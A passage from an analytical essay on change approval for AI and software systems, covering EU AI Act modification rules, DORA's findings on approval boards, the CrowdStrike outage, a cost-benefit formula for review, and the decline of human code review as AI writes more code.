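It's also unclear who decides that a change is material. Under the Code, a company must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the company must describe in its safety framework who holds them. The public version of OpenAI's framework gives the board of OpenAI Ireland the oversight role for Europe but doesn't name anyone who classifies changes. An engineer who thinks an update is risky may therefore not know whom to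 convince.

### Medical devices and two sets of rules

A high-risk medical device must satisfy both the AI Act and European medical device law, which classify changes differently. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that device law has no direct equivalent of a substantial modification. They also find it unclear how much detail a provider must document for a future change to count as predetermined.

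Until there are standards, one proposal would treat retraining as a substantial change if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the documentation. In one example, a patient triage program is built on another company's language model. When that company retrains its model, the program starts ranking and escalating cases differently. The program's provider would have to test it again, notify the outside body that assesses medical devices, and seek a new conformity assessment under both laws. In the meantime, the provider would go back to the last validated version.

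This is the safest reading for patients, but it makes the provider responsible for changes it didn't make or choose. A sensible provider would negotiate a contract that guarantees advance notice and continued access to the old version, though a small company may lack the bargaining power to get one.

The Digital Omnibus is meant to reduce the overlap. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the AI Act's requirements for AI in regulated products because other product law already gives equivalent protection. It can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but not Article 43, which requires reassessment after a substantial modification. Device makers may therefore have fewer duplicate requirements but still face two tests for whether a change needs approval. They can combine the assessments in one procedure.

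### The incentive to call a change minor

A provider that assesses its own system saves time and money by deciding that a change isn't substantial. It could also write its first assessment so broadly that almost any later change counts as foreseen. CERRE describes the scope of that assessment as a strategic choice for the provider.

The savings could be considerable. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that a conformity assessment would cost €3,000 to €7,500 for a typical high-risk system priced at about €170,000. If every monthly retraining counted as substantial, the vendor would pay €36,000 to €90,000 a year, or roughly a fifth to a half of the system's price. The estimate predates the final Act, and repeat assessments should be cheaper because the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product rules, lets a company reuse its tests for anything the change doesn't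 affect.

CERRE wants routine updates to remain outside the rules so that providers aren't discouraged from improving their systems. Developers would like this too, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave the CERRE project support or input. The argument is still good, since a vendor that can't afford to retrain its tool will leave a worse version in use. But it supports making planned changes easy more than setting a high threshold for unplanned ones, because a vendor that knows it will retrain every month can include this in its first assessment.

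Regulators rely mainly on providers' fear of being caught. National authorities can inspect systems after release, and a provider that breaks its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can also require outside assessment of recruitment tools and other Annex III systems if self-assessment isn't preventing harm. The fines are serious, but an authority has to notice a change before it can penalize the provider. Changes would be easier to notice if providers had to publish a short list of those they had classified as minor.

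### Whether any of these laws asks for need

None of these laws requires a company to show that a changed system is needed. The recruitment vendor must assess whether the attendance records make its tool unfair, but the AI Act doesn't require it to show that the records improve the tool's ranking of applicants. European data protection law separately limits companies to the personal data necessary for their purpose. SB 53 requires developers to state a model's intended uses, but not to prove that an existing model can't serve them.

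The Digital Omnibus does include a strict test of need for one narrow purpose, which is using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work, and must record why the sensitive data were necessary. A reviewer could require the same comparison with a less risky alternative for a browser.

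European lawmakers were therefore willing to require evidence that an addition was needed when it threatened people's privacy. The AI Act would require the vendor to justify using ethnicity data to check its tool for discrimination, but not to justify adding the attendance records that might cause that discrimination.

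## What approval costs software teams, and what a skipped check cost CrowdStrike

Developers of ordinary software have much more experience with change approval than AI companies, since some of them release changes several times a day. The best-known research on the drawbacks of approval comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), which has been part of Google Cloud since 2018. DORA surveys people who build and run software, and advises companies to stop asking outside boards to approve individual changes. In July 2024, however, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update without a staged release and crashed millions of computers.

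### What DORA found about approval boards

Many companies send important changes to a change advisory board, whose members come from outside the team that wrote the change. *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), which contains DORA's main test of such boards, surveyed almost 1,000 people about how their organizations approve changes and how well their releases go. DORA found them through email lists and social media, and asked them to pass the survey on. About 38% worked in the technology industry and 5% in healthcare or pharmaceuticals.

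DORA measured how often teams release changes, how long a finished change takes to reach users, how quickly teams restore service after a failure, and what share of changes cause a failure that needs repair. It used the answers to sort respondents into four groups. The lowest-performing group, 12% of the sample, typically released changes between once a month and once every six months, and about half of those changes failed. In the other three groups, the typical failure rate was 15% or less.

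Respondents whose organizations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group. DORA found no evidence that this kind of approval was associated with a lower share of failed changes. The survey data supported DORA's explanation that approval slows releases down, so teams release changes in larger batches, which do more damage when they go wrong. People who clearly understood their organization's approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group, so a company may gain something just by explaining its existing process.

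Despite the figure of 2.6, most teams with such a board would be above the lowest group. If half the respondents had one, about 17% of those with a board would be in that group, compared with 7% of those without.

Earlier surveys had similar results. A blog post, Continuous Delivery's *the 2014 state of devops report is here* (2014), reports that outside approval slowed teams considerably and did almost nothing for stability. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, also found that outside approval correlated with slower releases but not with the share of failed changes. But Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, based on more than 9,200 responses, didn't find that failures correlated with any specific practice, including automated testing. The missing correlation for approval boards is therefore weak evidence about whether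 boards prevent failures.

(One sentence in the 2019 report describes heavy approval as negatively correlated with failure rates, which would mean that boards go with fewer failures. This is probably a slip, because it contradicts the rest of the report.)

DORA's current advice, in *streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 survey. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people, but none of its key findings is about approval boards.

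### How far the surveys apply to dangerous systems

Some of the link between boards and poor performance follows almost by definition, because two of the four performance measures are about speed, and a team that waits for a weekly meeting can't release changes every day.

Bad releases may also lead companies to set up approval boards, since DORA notes that companies often add approvals after releases have gone wrong. A survey that questions people only once can't show whether the boards led to the bad releases or the reverse, so DORA's conclusion that more approval "will make things worse" is stronger than its evidence.

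For safety-critical systems, DORA's measure of failures is a bigger problem. Respondents chose from six ranges, the lowest of which was 0% to 15%, so a team would give the same answer even if a board reduced its failures from 14% of changes to 2%. The measure also counts a brief slowdown and a day-long outage as one failure each. A survey like this can't detect whether a board prevents one disaster in 10,000 changes.

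I think the surveys show that outside approval slows ordinary teams down and that any reduction in everyday failures is too small to notice. A company that runs a shopping site could reasonably drop its approval board on that evidence. The surveys don't justify doing so at a company that gives an AI system access to patient records, because they didn't measure the harm that company worries about.

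### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. CrowdStrike runs automated and manual tests on a new version of the program, then releases it to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other kind, "rapid response content", specifies which suspicious behavior the program should look for. CrowdStrike did not release this content in stages, because it wanted to respond to new attacks quickly and treated the content as configuration data, not code.

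In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a feature to detect attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate with each other. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in this feature, whose definition listed 21 inputs when CrowdStrike's program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first four updates that used the feature accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it.

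On July 19, CrowdStrike released an update that looked for a specific value in the 21st input. An automated checker passed the update because it also assumed there were 21 inputs. The program then tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

The fault affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024), and disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed. The number of Windows machines running Falcon took ten days to return to about 99% of its earlier level.

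CrowdStrike had relied on a stress test from March, the automated checker and the success of the four earlier updates. Microsoft's certification program had also tested the software, but only with the update files that existed at the time. Nobody had run the new file in the software itself before release. A test on one machine would probably have revealed the fault, since the crash came the next time Windows sent the software a notification of the relevant kind.

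A staged release would have limited the damage even without that test. If each crash cost the machine's owner $500, the total loss across 8.5 million machines was $4.25 billion. If CrowdStrike had started with one machine in a thousand and stopped when those crashed, the loss would have been $4.25 million.

CrowdStrike has since made both changes. It tests every new content update, releases it to a small group first, and waits for data from each group before moving to the next. Customers now have more control over when and where they receive these updates. CrowdStrike also corrected the number of inputs, made the program check that an input exists before reading it, and hired two outside firms to review the code.

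An approval board might well have approved the July update, because it was a small data file, four similar ones had worked, and the checker had passed it. The incident is therefore a better argument for tests and staged release than for boards, and it doesn't contradict DORA's advice. CrowdStrike was right that the file wasn't code, but it determined what code in the kernel would do, so the incident does show the danger of a screening rule that gives a whole type of change a faster route.

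### When a review pays for itself

Whether a review is worth its cost depends on how much harm it prevents. In money terms, it pays when

$$p \times s \times L > C + d \times V + (1-p) \times f \times B$$

On the left, $p$ is the share of proposed changes that are harmful, $s$ is the share of those that the review stops, and $L$ is the loss from each harmful change. On the right, $C$ is the cost of carrying out the review, $d$ is the number of days it delays a change, and $V$ is the value lost per day. The last term covers good changes that the review refuses, where $f$ is the share refused and $B$ is the value of each.

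At a hypothetical company, 2% of proposed changes are harmful, and each harmful change costs $5 million. A review that stops 60% of the harmful changes prevents an average loss of $60,000 per proposed change. If the review costs $15,000 and delays each change by ten days, at $3,000 a day, the total cost is $45,000 and the review saves money. But if it also rejects 5% of the good changes, worth $400,000 each, the average cost rises by $19,600 to $64,600, which is more than the loss it prevents.

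The table shows what happens when some of these figures change. Wrongful refusals count in every row except the first.

| Case | Average loss prevented | Cost of review | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change, ignoring wrongful refusals | $60,000 | $45,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary change | $60,000 | $64,600 | No |
| Automated tests have already stopped 40% of harmful changes | $36,000 | About $64,600 | No |
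| Urgent safety fix, where each day of delay costs $20,000 | $60,000 | $234,600 | No |
| One change in 10,000 is harmful, but causes a loss of $5 billion | $300,000 | About $65,000 | Yes |

In the third row, the review still stops 60% of the harmful changes that reach it, but fewer reach it because of the tests. A company should therefore judge a review board by the harmful changes it catches that the tests miss. If the tests are good, the board may not be worth having.

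In the last row, where a harmful change causes a catastrophic loss of $5 billion, this review would be worth its cost even if only one change in 46,000 were harmful. The formula probably understates the value of review here, because it treats one loss of $5 billion like a thousand losses of $5 million. A company might survive the thousand smaller losses if they were spread over many years, but not the single large one.

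The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. CrowdStrike's update hurt airlines and hospitals as well as CrowdStrike itself, and a company that counts only its own losses will review too little.

AI companies can measure the cost of a review and the delay, though OpenAI published how long its training pauses lasted but not what they cost. The risk of harm from a change and the value of a refused one are harder to estimate. A company can count how many past changes proved harmful, but that count is little help in judging its first browser or its first model with a new ability. It rarely learns whether a refused change would have been good, because nobody gets to use it. Sometimes a reform provides a clue. For example, surgery centers multiplied in American states that stopped requiring certificates of need for them.

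For catastrophic harm, the result depends on the unknown terms. If one change in 100,000 is harmful instead of one in 10,000, the average loss prevented in the last row falls from $300,000 to $30,000, and the review costs more than it saves. No AI company has made enough changes to tell these two rates apart from experience. The FAA couldn't quantify the benefits of its changed product rule either. The formula is still useful because people who disagree about a review can use it to find which figure they disagree about.

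### Delays, batches and routine sign-off

A delay is most harmful when the change is a safety fix. In the fourth row of the table, ten days of waiting cost $200,000, more than three times the loss the review would prevent. Many organizations have an emergency route for such fixes, but staff end up using their least practiced procedure when they are under the most pressure. DORA recommends making the normal process fast and reliable enough for emergencies too. For CrowdStrike, that could have meant an automatic test followed by a short first release stage, which would have delayed protection against new attacks only slightly.

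Batching makes each release riskier. If each change has a 2% chance of being harmful and a team saves up 20 of them for a monthly board meeting, the batch has about a 33% chance of containing at least one harmful change. When the release fails, the team has to work out which of the 20 changes caused it, and a rollback also removes the good ones. The faulty GPT-4o update also combined changes that had each looked beneficial.

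However, some tests of a whole AI system are too expensive to repeat for every small change. A company could release small changes one at a time after quick tests, then run the expensive tests every few months and compare the results with an older baseline. This would also help catch gradual decline.

Boards can also come to approve nearly everything without looking closely. According to Team Topologies, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that boards at financial firms approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none in all of 2019. The regulator questioned whether such boards were effective.

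But a high approval rate is weak evidence that a review is ineffective. The review in the invented example stops 60% of harmful changes and wrongly refuses 5% of good ones, but still approves about 94% of all proposals. A board that refuses nothing for a year is more suspicious, though developers may have fixed or withdrawn weak proposals before the meeting. A company could test its board by occasionally submitting a change with a deliberate fault, under controls that prevent its release, and counting how often the board notices. That would also give the company an estimate of $s$.

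A slow review gives people a reason to avoid it. They can split a large change into pieces too small to need approval, or call it an emergency. Boeing's staff proposed describing MCAS as an addition to an existing system, and an xAI employee edited Grok's live prompt without review. Software that blocks unapproved changes prevents unreviewed edits like the one at xAI, but it can't tell whether somebody has described a change honestly. A faster review would reduce the temptation to skip review or misdescribe a change.

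### When AI writes the changes

Review designed for the pace of human programmers may not keep up once AI writes most of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double engineers' output with AI. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the product.

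The company roughly reached its target in April 2026. By then AI had written about 90% of pull requests, and there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each handled about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%.

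The number of pull requests that people commented on rose by about two-thirds, so they hadn't stopped reviewing carefully. But the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, which is some evidence that quality didn't collapse. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, as well as incidents and code that is hard to maintain. For a system that can cause serious harm, the total number of failures also matters more than the rate, and a company that makes three times as many changes at the same failure rate will have about three times as many failures.

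The 2025 DORA survey is less reassuring because it linked AI use to more releases that need urgent repair, as well as to faster delivery. DORA covered far more companies than He and colleagues, who studied one, but it relied on respondents' reports rather than company records. The company they studied had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories, where the gains were largest, so its results are probably better than most companies should expect.

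People disagree about what humans should still review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees human review as the bottleneck and another that wants people involved at every step. The software company StrongDM tells its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". According to the paper, too much reviewing can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

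StrongDM's rule may work for software that is easy to test and repair. It would be reckless for a safety-critical system unless somebody had measured how many serious faults the automated reviewer catches. The reviewer may also share the weaknesses of the model that wrote the code, especially if they are the same model. Security rules often require someone other than the author to approve a change, and review by a second copy of the same model hardly meets that requirement.

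An overloaded reviewer could start by asking whether a change is needed, as Norway's medicines committee did. When AI lets developers write code with almost no effort, they will propose more changes of little value, and a reviewer can often reject one in minutes without looking for faults.

### Peer review, tests and extra scrutiny

DORA recommends that a colleague of the author review each change during development, with automated tests to catch faults early and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. A colleague usually understands the code better than a distant board and can respond the same day. DORA still recommends boards for coordinating teams and making business decisions, such as whether to accept more risk for an earlier release.

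Consulting the people who have to follow the process also helps. In Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, firms that involved employees heavily in change management were more than five times as likely to have a highly effective process as those that involved them little. This is another correlation, but employees do know which steps people avoid and why.

A colleague who reviews a change to an AI system often works towards the same deadline as the author, which weakens peer review. This matters much more for a new tool with access to patient records than for a corrected help message. A hospital's supplier could approve the help message within an hour, after a colleague's review and a set of tests. A retrained model could go through broader tests and a staged release, and the new tool could require a full review by people outside the team.

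Such a system works only if developers classify changes honestly and correctly. A second person can check the classification of a random sample of changes marked low-risk, which takes much less work than reviewing them all. If all 100 changes in a sample are classified correctly, probably no more than about 3% of the rest are misclassified. The supplier would still need a separate rule for the most dangerous changes, since one misclassified tool could do more damage than hundreds of faulty help messages.
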